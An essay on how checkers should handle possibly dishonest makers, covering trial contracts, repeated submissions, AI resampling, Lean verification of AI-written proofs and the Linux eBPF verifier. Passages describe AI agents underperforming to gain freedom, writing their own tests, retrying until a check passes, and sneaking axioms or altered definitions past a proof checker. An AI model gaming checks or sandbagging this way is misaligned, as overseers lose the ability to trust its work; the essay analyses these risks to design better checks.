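Hossain and colleagues also applied the model to cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, using rough published figures for costs and revenues. The critical threshold was near the customary 0.05 for drugs with about the median revenue in their category, and between 0.1 and 0.2 for a cancer drug earning about $5 billion. They describe this as validating the model, but the support is weak because they did not examine which drugs companies chose to submit or which approved drugs turned out to be useless. The results show that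 the customary threshold is compatible with the model and may be too strict for good drugs with modest sales.

In these models the maker collects a set amount of data and then stops. A real maker may watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary test pass useless products more often than its stated rate. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) design contracts that remain safe whenever the maker stops. They use a running measure of evidence, called an e-process, in which a useless product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching level a. The checker can then promise payments when the evidence reaches set levels. If entry costs 50, it could pay 200 when the evidence reaches 10 and another 1,500 when it reaches 50. A useless product would collect at most 200/10 + 1,500/50 = 50 on average, which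 is no more than the entry cost. Chugg and colleagues charge the maker only once, at the start, however many rounds of data follow. Bates and colleagues have a version that charges for each round, but the number of rounds must be fixed beforehand.

### When the maker is an AI system

Deterrence works only on a maker that can tell its bad work from its good work, since otherwise it does not know what to hold back. Tetenov (2014) shows that the C/R test can still protect the regulator from an uncertain maker, provided that the maker's reward does not grow faster and faster with quality. Without that condition, a small chance of a very large reward can make a trial worthwhile for the maker even when the regulator expects to lose. In one counterexample, a harmful product earns its maker nothing, a neutral one earns 1 and an excellent one earns 10. A trial costs 0.5, so the regulator passes half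 of neutral products. A company that gives its product a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being excellent can expect to gain 0.34 from a trial, while the regulator can expect to lose 0.06. An AI model that cannot recognise its own errors is even harder to deter, because it will submit wrong answers that it has rated as correct.

The maker must also care about the cost. A company loses $50 million on a failed trial, but an AI agent may lose nothing when a checker rejects its work. If the agent seeks acceptance and loses nothing by trying, C is zero, and any false-acceptance rate above zero makes bad work worth submitting. If the agent submits whatever it produces, strictness doesn't change what the checker receives, so the base rate is fixed and the checker can go back to the break-even rule. In both cases, the person or company running the agent usually pays for computing and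 wants something, so any fee or deposit should be charged to them.

The checker also cannot calculate C/R without knowing what the maker values. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that the designer of the rules knows neither an AI agent's preferences nor its abilities. Unlike a drug regulator, the designer can make rewards as large as deterrence requires, because rewards for an AI agent need not cost money. A capable maker can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse, so a poor score is weak evidence of inability. A checker that gives low scorers more freedom therefore gives capable systems a reason to underperform.

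Finally, all these models assume the evidence is genuine. Drug companies face legal penalties for falsifying a trial, but an AI agent that writes its own tests may face none.

### Trying again until something passes

Repeated submission can get bad work past a check that wrongly passes only 5% of it. Suppose a maker can submit the same work up to 20 times, each time to a new reviewer, and the reviewers err independently. The chance that bad work passes at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each reviewer passes 90% of good work, a pass at the first attempt multiplies the odds that the work is good by 0.9/0.05 = 18. Knowing only that the work passed at some point in 20 attempts multiplies them by about 1.6.

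The checker can recover the lost information by counting the attempts. Good work fails twice in a row 1% of the time, while bad work does so 90% of the time. If unchanged work passes at the third attempt, the odds that it is good are a fifth of what they were before anyone looked at it. This calculation does not apply if the maker has repaired the work in between, which is what an honest maker should do after a refusal. The checker then has to judge whether the changes fixed the fault or only got around the objection.

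The checker can also charge for each attempt. Tetenov points out in his slides that if one trial of a useless product loses money on average, so do twenty, as long as the company pays the full cost each time. A company whose good product fails a trial by bad luck will still find it worthwhile to try again.

The remaining remedy is to tighten the check to allow for repeated attempts. Passing only 0.25% of bad work at each of 20 attempts keeps the overall chance of accepting bad work below 5%. If the number of attempts is unknown, the checker can pass 2.5% of bad work at the first, 1.25% at the second, and half as much each time after that, so the total never exceeds 5%. The drawback is that good work rejected by chance at the first attempt then faces a stricter check.

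How much the checker should tighten its standard depends on the cost of further attempts. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus (2026), in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, studied trials that test several treatments, or one treatment in several groups of patients. In their model, the error rate allowed for each test is the cost of the whole study divided by the number of tests and by the reward for each success. If the study costs the same however many tests it contains, the allowed rate for two tests is half the rate for one, which is a Bonferroni correction. If the cost is proportional to the number of tests, no correction is needed. Drug trials fall between these cases. Where 5% is right for one test, Viviano and colleagues calculate 3.2% for two and 2.6% for three, and the rate never falls below 1.4%. A Bonferroni correction would allow 2.5% for two and 1.7% for three, and the rate would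 approach zero as tests are added. For an AI system that can make twenty attempts for little more than the cost of one, something close to the full Bonferroni correction seems right.

All of this requires the checker to know about the attempts. A maker that can run the check privately may try 20 versions and submit the one that passes. Viviano and colleagues assume that researchers register their plans beforehand, as US law requires for many clinical trials. A software project could get a similar effect by keeping some of its tests secret.

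### Repeated attempts by language models

AI developers also use repeated attempts on purpose. In *resampling*, a language model generates answers until one passes an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that an imperfect check limits accuracy, however much computing the developer uses. Suppose that a model answers correctly in 30% of attempts, and the check passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 27% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 3.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. About 89% of passing answers are therefore right, and more attempts cannot raise that share. With up to ten attempts, the developer gets a right answer 86% of the time and a wrong one 11%.

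Stroebl and colleagues had models write solutions to simple programming tasks, kept those that passed the original tests, and then ran a larger set of hidden tests on them. Of these, solutions from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model. When the researchers counted each wrong solution as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and it was zero if the loss was large enough.

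There is a best number of attempts to allow because tasks differ in difficulty. With the same check, 95% of passing answers are right on a task that the model gets right half the time, but only 15% are right on a task that it gets right 1% of the time. The easy task will almost certainly pass within five attempts, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that the share of passing answers that are wrong rises with the number of attempts needed to get a pass, and reports the same pattern when human experts re-marked answers to mathematical problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also reports more wrong passes on harder problem sets.

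Adding judges does not always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) found that a third of wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote makes passing answers less reliable if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct acceptances. This happened on the maths problems but not on a set of science questions.

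Iyengar also confirmed that wrong programs from stronger models pass a given set of tests more often than wrong programs from weaker ones. This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' passing solutions are more often wrong, because weaker models write more wrong programs overall. A false-acceptance rate measured on last year's model will probably be too low for this year's.

Some systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of any answer that passes. More attempts can then make the result worse, because they give the model more chances to produce a wrong answer with a very high score. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this can happen when the scores of wrong answers vary widely. It also derives a warning sign from the scores alone, so a developer can stop sampling early.

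False rejections harm resampling much less than false acceptances do. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that false rejections slow the search but that more attempts make up for them, whereas false acceptances permanently limit how well the search can do. A sound check, which never accepts incorrect work, imposes no such limit, and a maker can safely try as often as it likes.

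### When most makers are honest

Treating every maker as a potential cheat loses good work if most makers would never submit anything they knew to be bad. In the running example, switching from the lenient check to the strict one cuts the share of good work that passes from 90% to 70%, and the share of bad work from 30% to 10%. If a submission costs 50 and acceptance is worth 333, worthless work earns an average of 100 before that cost under the lenient check and 33 under the strict one, so submitting it is worthwhile only under the lenient check.

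Suppose honest makers submit 950 good pieces and 50 that are bad by accident, and H is 10 and B is 1. Some opportunists also have one worthless piece each, which they will submit if they expect to gain from it. The table shows the total loss from both kinds of error.

| Opportunists | Loss with the lenient check | Loss with the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | 335 |
| 30 | 335 | 335 |
| 100 | 545 | 335 |
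| 500 | 1,745 | 335 |

With no opportunists, the strict check is a mistake because it rejects 190 more good pieces to stop 10 more bad ones. But 30 opportunists among 1,000 honest submissions are enough to cancel the lenient check's advantage. If H were 2, about 280 would be needed. The table also slightly overstates the value of the strict check, because it leaves out honest makers who stop submitting. Someone with good work worth 60 can expect 54 under the lenient check, which just covers the cost of 50, but only 42 under the strict one.

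Tetenov (2014) partly supports the case for leniency. A regulator who thinks some proposals are good should always use a test a little more lenient than the one that deters every bad proposal, because the first bad proposals this attracts are only slightly harmful. But the more bad proposals the regulator expects, the closer the best test is to the fully deterrent one. Tetenov thinks it is often reasonable to expect many, since anyone can invent thousands of worthless school reforms.

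The number of opportunists is also hard to estimate, because a strict check deters some of them from submitting anything. A project that has received no worthless submissions for years may have no opportunists or hundreds who would submit if the check were looser. It could find out by temporarily loosening the check on work that can do little harm. The estimate may not stay accurate, though, because one person with an AI agent can now send as many submissions as 500 opportunists.

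If makers can pay a deposit, the checker may not have to choose. Under the lenient check, a deposit of 72 that makers lose if the checker refuses their work would make it unprofitable to submit worthless work. Makers of good work would lose about 7 on average, and the loss from errors would stay at 245 however many opportunists there were.

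## Accepting a proof that no one understands

When makers lose nothing by submitting work, only a sound check keeps bad work out. Mathematics comes closest to having one, because a computer can check a proof step by step without understanding it. Mathematicians began to want such checks partly because human referees cannot always finish checking a proof.

### Ninety-nine per cent certain

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that split the problem into many cases and used a computer to work through them. As Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, 12 referees studied it for four years. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published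 the full paper in 2005, with 339 pages and about 3 gigabytes of computer files.

By the break-even rule, 99% certainty justified publishing unless a false theorem does more than 99 times as much harm as losing a true one. Hales still wanted certainty, so he started a project to write out the proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Eleven years later, two programs, Isabelle and HOL Light, had verified all of it. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales estimates that the work took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. The verification included the computer calculations, so it settled the point on which the referees had given up.

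Refereeing can also fail without anyone noticing. Riehl quotes the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky, who was dismayed to find mistakes in his published and well-studied papers. He concluded that hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it looks like arguments known to be correct. His good record had partly reflected this lack of checking. Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, had doubts about one of his proofs. Study groups around the world were reading the theory it belonged to, but as far as he knew, they had all stopped before reaching that proof. Both mathematicians turned to computer checking.

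### What the kernel checks

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing and checking proofs in a formal language. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. The part of Lean that matters most is a small program called the *kernel*, which checks that every step of a proof follows from fixed rules. Here is a complete Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p":

```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop)
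    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first two lines state the theorem, where p and q are any two statements and h is a proof that both are true. The last line proves the theorem using `And.intro`, a rule that combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". The goal is "q and p", so the kernel checks that `h.right` proves q and that `h.left` proves p. If `h.left` came first, the kernel would reject the proof, because the first argument must prove q.

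The kernel makes the same check whether p and q are about prime numbers or oranges. A longer proof requires more of these comparisons but no more insight, so a computer can accept a proof that no mathematician could follow. A Lean proof is therefore a certificate. It can also use theorems that other people have already proved, and Lean's community library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 of them, according to Hales.

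The kernel is designed to be sound, but it is far from complete for ordinary mathematics because it rejects any argument with a gap, even if the conclusion is true and every expert could fill the gap. The maker has to supply each missing step, which used to take years for a major theorem. AI has made this much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

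### Seventeen million lines and no paper

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture by Bernhard Riemann about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. He conjectured that all the points where the function equals zero, apart from a known set of "trivial" zeros, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Thousands of published results assume that this is true.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he posted a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose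 version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he did not publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. The sketch in his note made no sense to experts, one of whom told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization."

The proof was too long for anyone to check by reading it. At 500 lines an hour, the pace recommended for reviewing software, one person would need about 34,000 hours to read the code, or 17 years of full-time work. Any such proof was also unlikely to be right, because people announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Suppose that one in a thousand is right, and that a very good referee passes 90% of correct proofs and 1% of wrong ones. A proof that passes this referee has only an 8% chance of being right. If the check passes only one wrong proof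 in a million, the chance is 99.9%. Accepting Alpöge's proof was therefore reasonable only if the Lean check almost never passes a wrong proof.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had explained how to find out, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He posed four questions about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
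2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The Lean and Mathlib communities spent a day on these questions. On 21 November, their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the proof had passed on all four counts and that they had full confidence in it.

### What a person still has to understand

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the intended one. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In other words, for every number n there should be a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. With Mathlib loaded, this attempt takes three lines:

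```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ,
    p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The proof is valid, but it proves nothing about twin primes. The arrow means "if … then", so the theorem is only that, for some p, *if* p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof chooses p = 0. Zero is never larger than n, so the "if … then" claim is automatically true. The intended statement has the sign for "and" in place of the arrow, and this proof would fail for it. Someone who looked only at the theorem's name and the kernel's result would accept the proof.

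Buzzard gives an example of the opposite mistake. His formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c if n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is less dangerous than accidentally making a statement too easy to prove, because nobody can prove the false statement and the failure will eventually lead someone to look at it again.

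Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who assumed that it did would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

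How much a person must understand depends on how many new definitions the statement needs. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is decent evidence against some mistakes, because if a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should exist. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it covers every simple group, which would make the theorem easy to prove and worthless.

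The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check in this respect, because Alpöge could use the statement already in Mathlib. It came from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires every function to have some value everywhere.

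A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Loeffler and Stoll's project included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard to complete if the basic definitions had been wrong. Maier reports another test, in which volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. According to this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The inequality does not involve the zeta function, so a reader can understand the result without relying on Mathlib's definition.

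### Compiling, comparing and looking for bugs

A checker may not have the hardware to compile the code. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He was right to insist, because code that has not compiled is not yet a certificate. For the Riemann hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. One of them, Michael Rubinstein, used servers at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled.

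Code can compile and still prove something other than what the theorem's name suggests. A dishonest maker could change a definition somewhere in 17 million lines so that "RiemannHypothesis" means something trivial, or could add the hypothesis as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore wrote a separate file that stated the theorem using only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared this statement with the theorem Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match. Rubinstein also found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

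On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, so it could be made to accept a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a report of the bug.

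A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. It inspected the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the week-old version that Kumar used had an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence, although he cannot rule out that the AI had seen a public report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it copied the relevant part of the kernel's design. Its agreement would therefore have added no evidence, as with the guru's followers in Goldman's example.

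Experts disagree about how much a second checker helps. Lawrence Paulson, in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), knows of no case of a second checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. De Moura, who created Lean, replies in effect that the false proof needed two different bugs, and that users who keep both programs up to date are still better protected. Paulson is right that the record is unimpressive, but de Moura has the better argument about what to do next, because each additional checker is another obstacle for a cheating maker, provided that its programmers did not copy the others.

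Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by de Moura, describes one called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers also made con-ron, a version in another programming language. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close human supervision, so con-leche is not fully independent of the maker of the Riemann proof, whereas people wrote nanoda and lean4lean.

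According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, Lean's own kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. The checks were run on an exported list of proof steps, so that any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere. Some runs were unfinished when the communities announced their confidence in the proof. By Maier's account, on the morning of 22 November Lean's kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the complete export.

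Four days after the announcement of full confidence, a group at Anthropic and Claude posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. Rubinstein checked it, and all six kernels accepted it after five hours. Because the new proof is so much shorter, far more people can repeat the check.

*The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a critic who announced a potentially fatal flaw in the proof on the first day. Two days after the Lean community's statement, she still maintained that the code did not prove the hypothesis. People with hundreds of thousands of followers shared her claims, but experts continued to accept the proof. Her false rejection was avoidable, because a real flaw would have to show up as a wrong definition, a failed compilation, a mismatch between the statements or a bug in the kernels, and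 other people could then reproduce it.

### A proof written for people

Another proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. The Stanford researcher Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil wrote that his colleague Brian Conrad had been studying it closely for months and that it was looking good so far. They had hoped to give Masullo a year to polish it, but Vakil released it early and asked readers to check it, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

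About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of different AI models (quoted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres, 2026). According to the news agency IANS (2026), Vakil said that the problems would have to be resolved before anyone could accept the proof. Neither report establishes that the problems are fatal, since AI models can report problems that don't exist and authors often repair real gaps.

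By ordinary standards, Vakil had good reasons for optimism. A leading expert with no obvious reason to mislead anyone had spent months on the draft. Yet Masullo's proof, which people can read, is still in doubt, and readers have to understand 940 pages before they can be sure of it. Alpöge's proof was accepted within a day even though nobody could read it. Readers only had to understand one statement and its definitions, and then run some programs.

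If the AI models had found no errors in Masullo's draft, mathematicians would have had somewhat more reason to trust it, but far less assurance than a kernel provides. Somebody would have to translate the draft into Lean before a kernel could check it.

### Whether a proof needs a reader

In 2025 Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, proposed a stricter rule for AI. She edits a journal in a field where papers are long and hard to referee, and she was extremely concerned about AI-generated proofs that look good but contain a subtle error. Under the norm in Riehl's talk, a mathematical text generated by AI does not count as a proof unless it meets both of these conditions:

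- The text comes in natural language, paired with a computer formalisation of all definitions, theorems and proofs.
- The proof assistant has accepted the formalisation, and human expert referees have vetted both the formalisation and the text.

Alpöge's proof does not meet these requirements, because he published no text for people to read. Rubinstein has used several AI models to write a guide to the proof, but the 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other claims and proves none of them outright. If the norm is a test of whether the hypothesis is true, it therefore produces a false rejection.

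Rejecting a proof because no one understands it makes more sense as a rule about what to publish and teach than about what to accept as true. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis for another theorem only has to know that it is true, and the Lean proof is enough for that. A journal's readers also want to know why it is true and whether the method works on other problems. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how "digested" they were. A result about the equations of fluid flow, which had both a readable proof and a Lean version, ranked first, and the Riemann proof ranked last.

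Another reason for referees to vet both the text and the code, as Riehl requires, is that the two may not match. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's announced result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which also describe fluid flow. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A correct Lean proof would still establish the theorem, but it would not show that the written argument works. Anyone who learned the method from the text would be relying on an argument that no kernel had checked.

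The mathematicians John Baez and Kevin Carlson have raised objections about importance and the time that refereeing takes. Tests of correctness don't measure importance, so the kernel accepts the three-line proof about p and q as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If expert referees had to review every correct AI proof, they could use up their time on theorems that nobody needs. If one referee spent a week on each of OpenAI's 722 papers, the work would take about 14 years.

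The labour of formalisation was a strong objection when a project like Hales's took 20 work-years. It is a weaker one now that AI can formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but people still have to vet the result. No referee can read and vet 17 million lines, so the norm is workable only if vetting means reading the statement and definitions and confirming that the proof passes the machine checks. A less demanding norm would require this vetting for every result, and a refereed explanation only for results that people want to build on.

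Fast formalisation can also cause problems later. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They think formalising mathematics badly would probably cause lasting damage. The classification of finite simple groups suggests one way this could happen. If later proofs build on thousands of AI-written definitions that nobody has read, a mistake in one definition could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it.

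The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) takes a more flexible approach than Riehl. A working group of mathematicians, computer scientists and other scholars published it on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. Quanta Magazine calls it the closest thing to a consensus among mathematicians on AI and authorship. It asks mathematical organisations to set standards for results obtained with automated tools, and suggests four possible requirements:

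- human descriptions of the central arguments
- formal verification "when appropriate"
- cross-checks between theoretical and computational results
- outside review before submission

The declaration says that individual mathematicians should disclose their tools, give precise references and provide formal proofs where this is feasible and appropriate, which would make reviewing easier. It also says that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review or community scrutiny. Alpöge announced his proof on his own website, but others began checking it immediately, and the certificate let strangers do so without his help.

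The declaration holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness and adequacy of their arguments, even if AI produced them. This rule is harder to apply to a proof that no one fully understands. Alpöge can answer for the theorem, because the kernels have checked it, but he cannot yet explain the whole argument. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, addresses this more directly by requiring a person to take responsibility for each submission and disclose how much of it they understand.

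## Refusing programs that cannot be proved safe

Lean checks a proof that somebody has already written. Most programs come without a proof, so an automatic check of ordinary software has to search for one and will sometimes fail to find it, even when the program is safe. The Linux operating system relies on such a check, which refuses every program it cannot show to be safe.

The Linux *kernel* is the central program that controls the computer's memory, files and network connections. (Lean's kernel is unrelated.) A part of Linux called *eBPF* lets people run their own small programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or record what a server is doing. A fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but a fault inside the kernel can crash the whole machine. The *eBPF verifier* therefore examines each program before it runs. If the verifier refuses a program,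 the kernel keeps running without it.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists what the verifier tries to establish, including that a program stays within the memory it may use, releases any locks it takes, avoids errors such as dividing by zero, and finishes. A program can meet all these requirements and still not do its job. For example, the verifier can accept a firewall that blocks the wrong traffic.

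### Following every path

The kernel used to check each memory access of a packet filter as it happened, and stopped the filter if the access was out of range. As Yu (2026), in *Evolution of Value Tracking in the BPF Verifier*, recounts, Linux began in 2014 to check programs once, before they start. The verifier does this by working out which values each variable could have at each point. Suppose a program uses a byte from a network packet to look something up in a table of 20 entries, numbered 0 to 19:

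```
i = first byte of packet   // i is 0 to 255
if i > 15, stop            // past this line, i is 0 to 15
i = i + 4                  // i is 4 to 19
read table[i]              // safe: the entries run from 0 to 19
```

The program will read an entry that exists, whatever packet arrives. If the second line had 16 instead of 15, `i` could reach 20, and the verifier would refuse the program.

*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the five records the verifier keeps of each value. Four are ranges like those above. Two cover the full 64 bits and two cover only the lower 32, and in each pair one range allows negative numbers and the other does not. The fifth records which bits are certain. For example, a four-bit value with the pattern 01?0 can only be 4 or 6, whereas a range of 4 to 6 would also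 allow 5.

At each "if", the verifier follows both branches separately, and it accepts the program only if every path is safe. Twenty branches in a row can produce more than a million paths. The verifier skips some paths that it can show are covered by earlier ones, but it refuses the program if it has to process more than one million instructions. An instruction counts each time it is analyzed. Loops reach the limit quickly because the verifier works through them one iteration at a time, according to *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*. A loop of 100 instructions that runs 10,000 times would reach it alone.

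### A safe program that fails

Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier refuses. It stores two reports, one after the other, in a space of 800 bytes. In simplified form:

```
n = write_first(space, 800)        // writes n bytes, at most 800
if n < 0, stop                     // a negative n signals an error
write_second(space + n, 800 - n)   // starts where the first ended
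```

The second report starts at byte n and is at most 800 − n bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 or earlier. The verifier, however, calculates separate ranges for the start and the length, each from 0 to 800, so by its calculation the report could end as late as byte 1,600. The ranges do not record that a late start always goes with a short length.

Developers can reduce false rejections by making the verifier more precise, but they cannot eliminate them all. In *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues noticed that when the verifier multiplied values that might be negative, it assumed the result could be anything. Linux adopted their more precise calculation.

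Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every calculation, whether it will ever finish. If an instruction that writes to forbidden memory is added to the end of a harmless calculation, the resulting program is unsafe if the calculation finishes and safe if it runs for ever. A check that always judged safety correctly could therefore be used to determine which calculations finish, so no such check can exist. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to every question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. An automatic check that always reaches a verdict and never accepts an unsafe program must therefore refuse some safe ones.

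The theorem assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, a checker could in principle test a program that always stops by trying every input, but this would take far too long. A single 64-bit input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying a billion of them per second would take 585 years.

The break-even rule shows when false rejections are worth accepting. Suppose 95% of submitted programs are safe, and the verifier passes 80% of the safe ones and none of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 programs, it refuses 190 safe ones and 50 unsafe ones. A refused program is nearly four times as likely to be safe as unsafe, but refusing it is still right if running an unsafe program does more than 3.8 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. That is probably true of any server that many people depend on.

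### What false rejections cost

Jia and colleagues searched the histories of three popular eBPF projects and found 72 changes that developers had made because the verifier refused a safe program. The search can't show how often the verifier refuses safe programs, and it misses programs that developers abandoned.

Developers most often responded, in 27 cases, by splitting or simplifying a program to fit within the verifier's limits. BMC, which speeds up the data store Memcached by answering some requests inside the kernel, should have needed only two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven and restrict the size of the data it could handle. Linux has since raised the limit, but large programs can still exceed it.

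In 22 cases, developers changed their code to influence the *compiler*, which translates it into machine instructions. In the networking project Cilium, the compiler had copied a memory address as if it were an ordinary 32-bit number, and the verifier then rejected the program's use of that copy as an address. The developers replaced a simple line of C with hand-written machine instructions, which the compiler would not change. Workarounds like this make a program harder to read, so people are less likely to spot mistakes the verifier does not check for.

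A refusal also does more harm if the maker cannot tell what to change. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 refusals from developers' reports and Linux's own tests. In 47% of them, the error code was just EINVAL ("invalid argument"). The most common message covered nine kinds of mistake. The messages also give the point where the analysis stopped, although the cause is often earlier.

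Zheng and colleagues wrote a tool, bpfix, that looks for the earlier point. They gave 75 faulty programs to an AI model, Qwen3.6 27B, which repaired 22 of them at the first attempt with the verifier's own log and 38 with bpfix's explanation. Better explanations can therefore make refused programs easier to repair without making the verifier more lenient.

In the same sample, 191 of the refused programs had real bugs, and the other 44 (19%) were correct as written. The share of correct programs among all refusals may differ, because people tend to report the refusals that puzzle them, and Linux's tests presumably include many programs with deliberate faults.

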